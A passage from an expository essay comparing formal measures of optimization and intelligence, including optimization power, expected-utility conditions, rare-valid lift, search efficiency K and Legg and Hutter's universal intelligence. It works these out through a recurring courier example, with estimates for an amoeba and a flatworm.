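α can be any positive number, and the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of x then takes −αu(x) bits plus a constant that is the same for every state. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore also minimises the average length of the description. For example, when someone turns a pile of timber into a house, the world takes fewer bits to describe in a code designed for worlds with houses.

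The equivalence is exact, but it does not fix how many bits correspond to one unit of utility. With a utility of 1 for the depot, 0 elsewhere and α = 1, the depot takes 3.09 bits to describe and any other place takes 4.09, so the flexible and misdirected couriers are 1 bit apart. With α = 10, they are 10 bits apart, although their behaviour and the dispatcher's preferences are the same. Wentworth notes that α can be chosen freely, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the extra bits are simply extra units of utility under another name.

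Wentworth argued, in reply to a reader, that compression gives a meaningful measure of how large a change is. The reader had imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and an agent that likes three quarters of its states. Satisfying that agent shortens the description only to 99.58 bits, however strongly it prefers those states. Wentworth considered this an advantage, because an agent with so large a target is easy to satisfy. The reply works for an agent that either likes or dislikes each state, since we can count the liked states. Graded utilities don't give us a set of liked states to count, and the size of a change depends on α.

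The equivalence is more useful for separating two kinds of failure. The average description length equals the entropy of the outcomes plus the KL divergence, which measures in bits how far the actual distribution is from the desired one. With α = 1, the wandering courier's 4.02 bits are almost all entropy, while the misdirected courier's 4.09 bits are all divergence.

### Seven conditions and an impossibility result

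After these attempts, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what a utility-based measure should satisfy. They assume a finite set of outcomes, a baseline distribution, the distribution that the agent's action produces, and a utility function. Their conditions are:

- **Continuity:** small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- **Invariance under positive scaling:** multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score the same.
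- **Invariance under translation:** so does adding a constant to all of them.
- **Zero for unchanged expected utility:** an action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores 0.
- **Strict monotonicity:** of two actions, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
- **Convex-linearity:** if an agent picks between two plans with a weighted coin, the score is the weighted average of the two plans' scores.
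- **Interesting and not weird:** the measure should lead to insights that expected utility does not, and shouldn't break when someone adds an impossible outcome.

They prove that a measure meets the first six conditions only if it is expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit. Convex-linearity means that the score must be an average of scores for single outcomes. Strict monotonicity means that these single-outcome scores must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. A standard theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the scores equal the utilities, up to a shift and a change of unit. The zero condition fixes the shift by requiring the baseline to average 0. Only the unit is left to choose, and the two invariance conditions ensure that it does not depend on how the utilities are written down.

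For the couriers, one such measure is the rise in expected utility over the baseline, divided by the difference in utility between the depot and the station. The flexible courier scores 15/16, or about 0.94. This score is sensible but adds no information beyond the success rate.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the first six conditions don't contradict one another and the clash comes only from the seventh, which has no formal statement. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the theorem "moderately strong evidence", because a cleverly chosen unit might still produce something interesting. The six conditions also require that the agent cares about something, an assumption the post does not state. If we multiply a utility function by smaller and smaller positive numbers, the score stays the same, but in the limit, where every utility is zero, the zero condition requires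 a score of 0. This breaks continuity, so we have to exclude an agent that is indifferent to everything.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six conditions. The wandering courier's 0.25 bits violate the zero condition, and the risky plan's higher score violates strict monotonicity. The measure is also not continuous. If the dispatcher gradually comes to value a second place as much as the depot, the score for reaching the depot stays at 4 bits until the two values are exactly equal, then drops to 3.

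Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity and defining the amount of optimization as the smallest change to the baseline that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility as the agent did. An agent that changes a great deal for little benefit then gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure the change by KL divergence and add a matching penalty for actions that lower expected utility.

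| Courier | Expected optimization power, bits | Rise in expected utility, depot–station gap = 1 | Garrabrant's proposal, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 4 | 0.94 | infinite |
| Fixed-route | 3 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| Wandering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Misdirected | 0 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

The last two columns correctly give the wandering courier a score of zero. Garrabrant's proposal gives the flexible courier an infinite score because KL divergence, in the direction MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use, becomes infinite when the agent rules out places that the baseline allows. A courier that never fails would also score infinity in a town of two places, so the measure doesn't reflect the size of the target for such couriers.

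A measure of optimization may not need utilities. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one researcher argued that agents need utilities to choose between gambles, whereas optimization only means that a system moves up an ordering. Evolution, for example, produces mutations and some die out, but nothing in the process chooses between gambles. On that view, Yudkowsky's measure does not need to satisfy strict monotonicity, though it still needs a baseline.

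### Whose baseline?

The choice of baseline can change the score by almost any amount. A ball landing in the hole of a pinball table scores many bits if the baseline gives every point on the table the same probability, but almost none if the baseline accounts for how balls roll on slopes. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised the vast number of ways in which the laws of physics might break. If the baseline gives all of these possibilities equal weight, anything that prefers the laws unbroken looks like an extremely strong optimizer.

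People also choose baselines without noticing. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that a solution obvious to a human seems to deserve little credit, even if a chimpanzee could never find it, because the human compares it with what people can do effortlessly rather than with random noise. If everyone in the couriers' town knows road A, arrival has a baseline probability of at least 0.75 and is worth at most 0.42 bits instead of 4.

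When there are three ranks, a new baseline can reverse which plan scores higher, although with two ranks it changes the couriers' scores but not their order. The risky plan scored higher than the safe one when all three outcomes were equally likely under the baseline. If the baseline probabilities are instead 1/4 for the best outcome, 1/8 for the middle one and 5/8 for the worst, the safe plan scores 1.42 bits and the risky plan scores 1 bit.

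Some critics object to any baseline that rests on an observer's beliefs, because an observer who understands a machine perfectly is never surprised by what it does. To someone who knew everything, nothing might seem to count as an optimizer. The usual reply is that the observer asks how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, and can ask this while knowing that one is.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's thread uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose the observer thinks the room would have a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. This score does not fall if the observer learns more about the robot, but it rises if the observer becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy without it.

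The critics answered that a world without the robot is still imaginary. One reply was to run a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, putting the robot in it once, and recording what happens each time. This is the best answer to the objection, and it works whenever the experimenter can remove the optimizer and knows what to leave in its place. It can fail in cases like the couriers, because without a courier the parcel never leaves the dispatcher's office, so its probability of reaching the depot is zero and its arrival scores infinitely many bits. To get a finite score, the experimenter has to replace the courier with another carrier, and again has to choose which one, such as a random walker or an average resident.

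A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it seems. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for a process that produced them. A reader compared this to a common misuse of p-values, because it considers only how improbable the event is without an optimizer. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result, which has a baseline probability of 1/1,024, is evidence against an optimizer. The reader is right, because we also need to know how probable the result would be with an optimizer at work.

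### Easy acts with excellent results

Another objection from the same thread imagines two buttons that take the same effort to press. One brings about the best possible world by the agent's standards, and the other delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits. Someone whose greatest wish is to watch television at home also reaches the top of their own ranking every evening, though few people would call that impressive optimization.

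A more realistic baseline removes much of the difference. If the baseline is a random press, each result has a probability of 1/2, so the best world is worth 1 bit and the taco 0. The critic anticipated this reply but found it unsatisfying. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a baseline that reflects this must already include an account of what is easy and what is hard. The critic thinks finding that baseline is nearly the whole problem.

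A reader raised a similar complaint to Yudkowsky in 2008, comparing a climber who can only walk uphill with one who can find the highest peak in a range. If the two landscapes are the same size and the two summits equally rare, both climbers score the same, though the second seems more capable. Yudkowsky replied that optimization power measures how rare the result is, not how much effort it takes, which depends on who is searching. He added that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain, and *Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

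Anyone who gives that reply can no longer claim that the bits measure skill. The two-button example is consistent with using optimization power to describe results, but it shows that a definition of intelligence needs something more, such as a penalty for the resources used and a test across many tasks.

### Comparing whole paths with a passive baseline

Optimization power is usually a score for the final state. Scoring the whole path to that state is awkward when states are only ordered, because ranks can't be meaningfully added or averaged. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that one can only pick out a rank along the path, such as the lowest or the median, and that the choice is arbitrary.

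Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, avoids this by giving probabilities to whole paths. The baseline P₀ says how likely each path is under passive dynamics, meaning without the system's control, and P says how likely each path is with it. There is no ranking, only a division into valid and invalid paths. What counts as valid depends on the subject: physically possible for a gas, for example, or coherent for a text. The measure concerns a set V of valid paths that are rare under the baseline, with a small total baseline probability δ. The score, which Chattopadhyay calls the rare-valid lift, is the proportional increase in the probability of that set:

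I = (P(V) − δ) ÷ δ

A passive system scores 0, and a system that always follows a path in V scores (1 − δ)/δ. If V contains every path that ends at the depot, δ is 1/16. The flexible courier then scores 15, the fixed-route courier 11, the wandering courier 0 and the misdirected courier −1. For a system that always succeeds, log₂(1 + I) equals the optimization power of arrival, which is 4 bits here. In the terms of the 2023 theorem, the lift is again expected utility, with a utility of 1 for paths in V and 0 for all others, and a scaling factor of 1/δ.

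Chattopadhyay proves a lemma about what any lift requires. If the system raises the probability of V from δ to p, the KL divergence of P from P₀ must be at least

p log₂(p/δ) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − δ))

For the fixed-route courier, with p = 0.75, this minimum is 2.21 bits. The actual divergence, counting only where the courier ends up, is 3.19 bits, because the misses also fall in one place instead of being spread over the town. A large divergence does not imply a positive lift, since the misdirected courier diverges from the baseline by 4 bits and has a negative lift.

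The main physical example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a gate to sort the fast ones from the slow. The passive probability that a gas left alone will undergo even a modest fall in entropy, 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin, is about e⁻⁷²⁴³, or 10⁻³¹⁴⁶. A demon that reliably produces that fall has a lift of around 10³¹⁴⁶, before counting the resources the demon uses to measure, remember and erase.

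Chattopadhyay also applies the measure to writing, assuming about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of up to roughly 20 words, of which about 10⁷ are exemplary. If all sentences are equally likely at baseline, δ is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. An expert human writer who always produces an exemplary sentence therefore has a lift of 5 × 10¹⁴. The estimate for the language model GPT-5 is an eighth of that, because its prose measured 0.74 bits of entropy per character, compared with 0.77 for books from Project Gutenberg, a difference of 3 bits over 100 characters.

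These two numbers are weak evidence of how well either one writes. The calculation assumes that the human succeeds perfectly instead of measuring it, and slightly more predictable prose doesn't necessarily contain fewer excellent sentences. Chattopadhyay describes the entropy figure as only a proxy and the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The lift also grows very quickly with the size of the system. A demon that sorts 100 molecules by speed scores at most about 2.4 × 10⁹, well below the human writer. The same rule applied to a cubic millimetre of air scores at least 10 to the power of 4.5 × 10¹⁴, only because there are more molecules to sort. Chattopadhyay accepts that a poor baseline can inflate or suppress the lift, and treats the choice of baseline, valid set and level of detail as part of the measurement.

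The paper's larger claim is that a high lift requires a system to simulate itself and its own future actions. The supporting theorem concerns the lift that a system can achieve within its own simulation, and puts an upper limit on it:

I ≤ (α − 1)Φ

Φ is the share of the rare-valid paths, weighted by baseline probability, that the simulation correctly picks out, and α is the largest factor by which the system can make any of those paths more likely. If Φ is small, so is the lift. But the proof assumes that the paths the simulation misses become no more likely than at baseline, which rules out success by habit or lucky design. The fixed-route courier reaches a lift of 11 by knowing one road, and could do so without any model of its own future actions or the town.

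## Counting the cost of getting there

Agents that achieve the same results have the same optimization power, however they achieved them. Suppose the fixed-route courier carries enough cash to pay the road crew to lift the barrier on road A. This courier now reaches the depot in all four layouts and scores 4 bits, the same as the flexible courier, without having learned anything about the town.

*"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* makes the same objection to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. A billion dollars would greatly increase most people's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but nobody would call the money intelligence. Physical strength, good looks, charm and powerful friends have the same effect. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* adds authority and trust to the list. A head of government gets things done mainly because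 millions of people accept the office as legitimate.

One reader replied that money is not part of the agent. If the agent is an algorithm that an experimenter drops into one environment after another, it brings only its way of choosing actions, and a bank balance is part of the environment. This works for money but less well for charm and strength, which depend on a person's body just as intelligence does. The essay suggests another distinction, that intelligence helps an agent both choose plans and carry them out, while wealth and charm mostly help with carrying them out. That fits ordinary usage, but an observer who sees only results often can't tell whether an agent succeeded because it chose a good plan or because it had plenty of money.

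### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky put the resources into the formula. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), he proposed that to speak of intelligence we should divide:

intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

He had already suggested this in *Optimization*, after hearing a senior AI researcher propose measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought these should count as resources the system uses, not as what it achieves. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* uses the division to address the case of someone who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, adopted it as a working definition in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), which calls it "still imprecise".

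The division also explains why Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though it produced the butterfly and no engineer can make one. Evolution took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments. He expects human engineers would do far better with the same time and number of experiments.

"Cross-domain" adds a requirement of breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was very good at optimizing chess positions but could do nothing outside chess.

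Breadth helps to exclude strength, which is useful for fewer goals, but it does not exclude money. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job or country, at any time from 1900 to 2020. Knowing when American presidents were born and died helps much less often, although people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. So only dividing by the resources used can keep a billionaire's wealth from counting as intelligence.

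### What the division leaves undefined

The formula needs one number for resources, but time, memory, energy and money have no common unit. In an economy, market prices provide one. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky objected that someone has to set those prices, and foolish investors set them badly. Similarly, if a mind values one unit of memory as much as two units of processor time, an observer can't tell whether memory is really worth twice as much or the mind uses its processor poorly.

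Some resources are never used up. A courier who charms the road crew into lifting the barrier uses up nothing, so dividing by the resources used doesn't count the charm against the courier. Counting everything an agent has, used up or not, would include charm, but it would also count added hardware against an AI system. Bacteria might then outrank people because they have so few resources, even though they achieve little.

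Division also assumes that twice the resources should yield twice the bits, which is false even for blind search. Someone who draws outcomes at random and keeps the best gets about 1 bit from 2 draws, 10 bits from 1,024 draws and 20 bits from a million. The method stays the same, but the score falls from half a bit per draw to about 0.00002. Equal ratios can also mislead. In an example from Yudkowsky, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The second mind is probably much better designed, because 80-bit results are about a trillion times rarer than 40-bit results.

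An easy task can also score extremely well. One reader compared two ways to fill a file with ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two files qualify, all ones or all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the file must play as a pleasant song. This is much harder for a programmer but scores fewer bits because many more files qualify. Dividing the score by the resources used makes the problem worse, since the task with the higher score also needs fewer resources.

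Yudkowsky replied that the first task only seems easy because people find its rule without noticing any effort. Someone who could only submit files to a checker that answers yes or no would find it harder than the song. This is true, but it means the costs should include the work of finding the rule. He had mentioned such a measure as an alternative, the amount of earlier optimization needed to achieve the same result with no more resources, but did not say how to calculate it.

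The economist Robin Hanson thought dividing by total resources made little sense. He preferred a production function, which relates output to several inputs and shows how much one more unit of each would add. Yudkowsky answered that this still needs a way to value inputs and outputs, but he conceded that his own division was "handwaving". He said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another if it does better with the same resources. Under that ordering, the flexible courier outranks the fixed-route courier when neither has cash. If only the fixed-route courier has cash, their equal results don't settle who is more intelligent.

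### The cost of a blind search as the unit

Taking the ratio of two costs in the same unit avoids having to convert different kinds of cost into a common unit. The idea behind the ratio predates it. The AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, quoted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution rapidly in what looks like an immense search space. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) turned a similar idea into a formula.

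Their starting point was the proposal by Fields and Levin that competent navigation is what cognition has in common across very different bodies. A cell that switches genes on and off moves through a space with one dimension for each gene, much as the frog moves through water. To score such movement, Chis-Ciure and Levin adapted the vocabulary that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had developed for human problem solving. A problem space has five parts:

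- **States (S)** are the configurations that matter to the problem, including the starting states and the target set. For a courier, they are positions in the town.
- **Operators (O)** are the elementary moves from one state to another. Each has a cost, such as one unit per block walked.
- **Constraints (C)** are the pairs of state and operator that are impossible, such as walking through a barrier.
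- **Evaluation (E)** gives each state a number according to the system's own aims.
- **Horizon (H)** is the number of steps ahead that the system takes into account.

The score, which they call search efficiency, is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind ÷ τ_agent)

τ_blind is the expected total cost of reaching the target set for a random walker that chooses among the allowed moves without bias. τ_agent is the expected total cost for the agent, with the same moves, costs and constraints. K is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance and rises by 1 with each tenfold drop in the agent's expected cost.

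Suppose the random walker needs 160 moves on average to find the depot. The flexible courier needs 6 moves when road A is open and 14 when it is closed, because it has to walk back from the barrier. Road A is open on three days in four, so the courier averages 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 14 = 8 moves, and K is log₁₀(160/8) = log₁₀ 20 ≈ 1.3. A courier who needed 16 moves would score 1.0, although both couriers would get 4 bits of optimization power.

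The formula heavily penalizes agents that sometimes get stuck. The fixed-route courier stops permanently when road A is closed, so its expected cost is infinite and K is minus infinity, as it is for the misdirected courier. If it instead gave up after 6 moves and wandered at random for another 160, its average would be 46 moves and K would be 0.54. One rare failure can therefore outweigh everything else the agent does, unless the observer caps its cost.

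Chis-Ciure and Levin also show that K adds up across independent stages if the overall cost ratio is the product of the stages' ratios, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For example, suppose a parcel locker has 16 possible door numbers and 10 possible codes, and opens only when both are right. Someone guessing at random needs 160 tries on average, while a courier who has narrowed the choice to 2 doors and 4 codes needs 8. The overall K is therefore log₁₀(160/8) ≈ 1.3. Narrowing the doors contributes log₁₀(16/2) ≈ 0.9 of this, and narrowing the codes contributes log₁₀(10/4) ≈ 0.4.

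Stages that follow one another usually don't meet this condition. If the locker confirms the right door before asking for the code, the random guesser needs only 16 + 10 = 26 tries and the courier 2 + 4 = 6. K is then 0.64, about half the sum of the separate scores for the door and the code. Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to add scores across the levels of an organism to find where its intelligence lies. To do that, they would have to show that the levels combine as the door and code do when the locker gives no hints.

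### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate K for two simple organisms. One is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls toward the chemical cyclic AMP. They treat about 500 patches of the cell's surface as the states and the bulges it pushes out as the operators. Each bulge is about 3 micrometres long, and a new one forms roughly every 15 seconds. The constraints are the membrane's tension and limited area, the evaluation is the energy the amoeba spends on moving, and the horizon is about one step of 0.3 seconds.

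The amoeba has to travel 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths, to reach food. In experiments, such cells spread at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute when they crawl at random. Dividing the squared distance by that rate gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds for the blind search. Chis-Ciure and Levin use 100 seconds as the time for an amoeba that follows the chemical. That amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times faster, and K, the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is 2.18 to 2.30. Another standard formula halves the blind search time, which lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

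The blind time may be an underestimate, since a random walker in a large dish could take much longer to find one particular patch of food. But the 100 seconds looks too short. If the cell advances one bulge at a time, travelling 100 micrometres takes about 33 bulges and 500 seconds, which lowers K to about 1.5 or 1.6.

The other organism is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which Levin had already used in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* as an example of efficient movement through the space of gene activity. In a solution of barium chloride, about 83 per cent of the worms lose their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appears after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms have normal-looking heads that tolerate barium. The tolerance is gone after 30 days in fresh water, so it is not a permanent genetic change. About 2,700 gene transcripts, 1.98 per cent of the total, differ in activity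 in the new heads.

For the worm, the states are the densities of different cell types and the voltages along the body. The operators are cell division, migration and specialisation, and the constraints include the signals that distinguish head from tail. The evaluation compares the worm's proportions with those of uninjured worms, and the horizon is about six hours.

The blind search takes place in a different space. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a change in exactly ten of the 2,700 genes, which allows about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. They let 100,000 stem cells each try a new combination every 30 hours. Trying them all once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worms took 37 days, about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21. (The paper also describes the saving as "ten-billion-fold", which does not fit its own figure of 10²¹.)

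They call this a minimum because they let the blind search choose from a short list of 2,700 genes instead of all 138,026 sequences, use every stem cell, and skip adjusting proteins after gene expression. These choices lower K. Drawing ten genes from the full list would raise it to about 38.

The figure of ten genes is an assumption, and K depends heavily on it. If the right three genes were enough, K would be about 3. If two were enough, blind search would take 45.5 days and K would be about 0.1, so the worms would have done hardly better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, K would fall by 6. The experiments show that the worms change a small part of their gene activity, but not how many of those changes they need.

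### A stronger opponent

Blind search is also a weak baseline because it never keeps a partial success. Suppose each of the ten changes helps the worm a little by itself. The 100,000 cells could then try all 2,700 single changes in one 30-hour round, keep the best, and repeat. Ten rounds would take 12.5 days, and compared with this search, the worm's K would be about −0.5. The experiments do not show whether single changes help, but since K could drop from 21 to below zero with a different baseline, 21 is not a firm lower limit on the worm's intelligence.

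*Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) starts from a better opponent when it compares ways of solving a cube puzzle. Its simplest program places pieces at random but goes back when it gets stuck and does not repeat unproductive paths. The paper scores each program by its effective branching factor b*, which is the average number of new positions that the program generates from each one. If N is the total number of positions generated, b* is the solution of

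1 + b* + (b*)² + … + (b*)⁶ = N

A program that never tries a wrong branch generates 7 positions and has a b* of 1, while one that generates 127 has a b* of 2. The same approach would work for the couriers. If someone who wanders at random but remembers dead ends needs 20 moves, the flexible courier's K against that baseline is log₁₀(20/8), or 0.4 instead of 1.3.

Chis-Ciure and Levin chose blind search as the baseline because it is neutral. A cleverer baseline would build in someone's idea of a sensible search, perhaps one that suits animals with brains. They acknowledge that K is only as good as the blind search behind it, and that the observer must choose the space to search. For a small circuit of brain cells, the random walk could run through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes, and each choice would change K. In their view, the formula's advantage is that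 researchers must state these choices openly to use it.

That is an advantage, but it does not make scores from different spaces comparable. When two agents face the same problem, the blind cost cancels out and the difference in K depends only on the agents' own costs. The blind cost does affect the comparison when the problems differ, as with the amoeba's score of 2 and the flatworm's 21. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K corrects for the difficulty of the task because both costs grow with the size of the space. But an agent that already knows the way does not necessarily have a higher cost in a larger space. If the random walker needs a thousand times as many moves in a bigger town and the courier's route stays the same length, K rises by 3 with no change in skill.

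Sceptics might also say that a formula adds nothing because organisms obviously beat blind search. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that numbers can be compared and refuted. The amoeba estimate comes closer to that standard than the flatworm estimate, because experimenters can time both a cell that follows the signal and one that crawls at random, whereas nobody can time the flatworm's blind search.

Both estimates are based only on time, although Chis-Ciure and Levin describe K as a saving in physical work, which is measured in units such as joules. Time is a fair substitute if the agent and the random walker use energy at the same rate. Neither estimate includes the time or energy spent acquiring the skill, through evolution for the amoeba and the flatworm and through learning the roads for the flexible courier.

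### Work per unit of lost information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, needs no random search to compare the agent with. Fagan, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, defines intelligence, written χ, as a physical efficiency:

χ = goal-directed work ÷ information irreversibly processed

The information is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. Processing is irreversible when different states end up the same, as when someone overwrites a note, because the result no longer shows which state came before. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases at least a minimum amount of heat, and Fagan extends this to other conserved quantities, such as electric charge and angular momentum.

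Fagan calculates the work by taking everything the agent could have influenced and subtracting what would have happened with a passive object in its place. The difference is the energy the agent put in, plus any stored energy it released in its surroundings. Only the part relevant to the goal counts. For example, someone who wants a landslide and starts it by moving one stone gets credit for far more work than moving the stone took, while someone who only watches the landslide gets none.

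This brings back the objection about wealth and strength. Suppose two people make the same decision with the same amount of irreversible processing, but one presses a button that opens a dam and the other empties a bucket. If the goal is to move water, the person at the dam scores far higher because of the equipment. A mathematician who proves a theorem moves very little and might score close to zero. Fagan treats the agent's boundary as something to calculate, choosing the smallest one that gives the highest efficiency. That might place the dam inside the agent, but the score would still depend on the water behind it.

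| Measure | What earns credit | What counts as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | A result that is rare under the baseline | Nothing |
| Efficient cross-domain optimization | Rare results in many domains | All resources used, in no stated unit |
| Search efficiency | Reaching the target set | The observer's cost for each move; time in both biological estimates |
| Fagan's χ | Physical work toward the goal | Irreversibly processed information |

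What counts as cost can change which courier ranks higher. Suppose a planning courier studies a map and the list of closures for an hour, then reaches the depot in 6 moves. If only moves count, the planner's K is log₁₀(160/6) ≈ 1.43, higher than the flexible courier's 1.3. If time counts and each move takes a minute, the planner needs 66 minutes and K falls to 0.38, while the flexible courier's stays at 1.3. Fagan's measure would count only what the planner's brain irreversibly processed during the hour, so slow thought that erased little would add almost nothing to the total.

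## Averaging performance over all environments

Yudkowsky wanted intelligence to mean optimization across many domains, but he gave no rule for combining the domains into one score. Legg and Hutter had published one two years earlier. Their rule adds up an agent's performance over every environment a computer program could describe, giving simpler environments more weight.

### From seventy definitions to one

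Legg and Hutter defined intelligence in words before they expressed it as a formula. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) defines it as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions they had collected: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. They found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Together, these features give their definition.

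Many definitions on the list lack these features. For the psychologist Lewis Terman, intelligence was "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and for Edwin Boring it was whatever intelligence tests measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter argue that reasoning, planning and learning are implicit in their definition, because an agent without them would fail more often. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones an agent has. This choice, which the survey did not require, lets them score an agent without looking inside it.

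They also left out resource limits, which several of the AI researchers had included, so their formula doesn't penalize an agent for using more memory, energy or thinking time. In their view, a clause about limited resources is "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if every real agent faces such limits anyway, and wrong if the limits could disappear, because a machine built on a vastly more powerful kind of computer would still be intelligent. A rat with human abilities also wouldn't count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

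### Building the formula

The agent and the environment take turns, as in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

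Rewards arrive over time, so the formula needs a way to add them up. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but the explorer takes the lead after 640 cycles. Researchers often compare such agents by discounting, which means multiplying a reward *i* cycles ahead by γ^*i*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. But whoever picks γ decides how far ahead an agent should look. With γ = 0.95, for example, the agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead.

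Legg and Hutter wanted one definition without such a setting. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment has its own timetable of payments. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then simply its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

where E is the average over all the ways the interaction could go, weighted by their probabilities.

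In the formal definition, the "wide range" of environments is every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including those that involve chance. For example, a short program can calculate that each side of a coin has a probability of 1/2, even though no program can predict a long run of tosses. There is no limit to how complex these environments can be, so there are infinitely many of them and they can't all have the same weight.

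Legg and Hutter take the weights from Occam's razor, the principle that among hypotheses that fit the data, we should prefer the simplest. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. For an agent that follows the razor to do well on average, simple environments have to count for more.

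They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ on a given reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that weights of this kind add up to at most 1.

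A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a world full of intricate detail in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. They still assign this world a low weight, because Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about its whole world, including the parts that don't affect its reward.

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results gives universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

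Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* shows that this equals the agent's value in one large mixture of environments. Υ is therefore the reward to expect for an agent placed in a world drawn at random, with simple worlds more likely than complex ones.

### The couriers' scores

Suppose a courier gets a reward of 1 for reaching the depot and 0 for ending anywhere else. Suppose also that the layout with all roads open has a complexity of 1 bit, and each layout with one road closed has a complexity of 3 bits because its program must also state which road is closed. These figures are only illustrative. A real town would take far more bits to describe, and the full sum has infinitely many other terms.

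| Layout | Weight | Flexible | Fixed-route | Wandering | Misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0 |
| A closed | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |
| B closed | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0 |
| C closed | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Total | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.055 | 0 |

The flexible courier gets the maximum score. The fixed-route courier fails in a quarter of the layouts but still gets 86 per cent of the maximum, because more than half of the total weight is on the layout with no obstacle. If every layout had a complexity of 2 bits, the scores would equal the success rates. An obstacle usually takes extra bits to describe, so the cases James cared about most, such as the frog under the jar, tend to count for less than cases with no obstacle.

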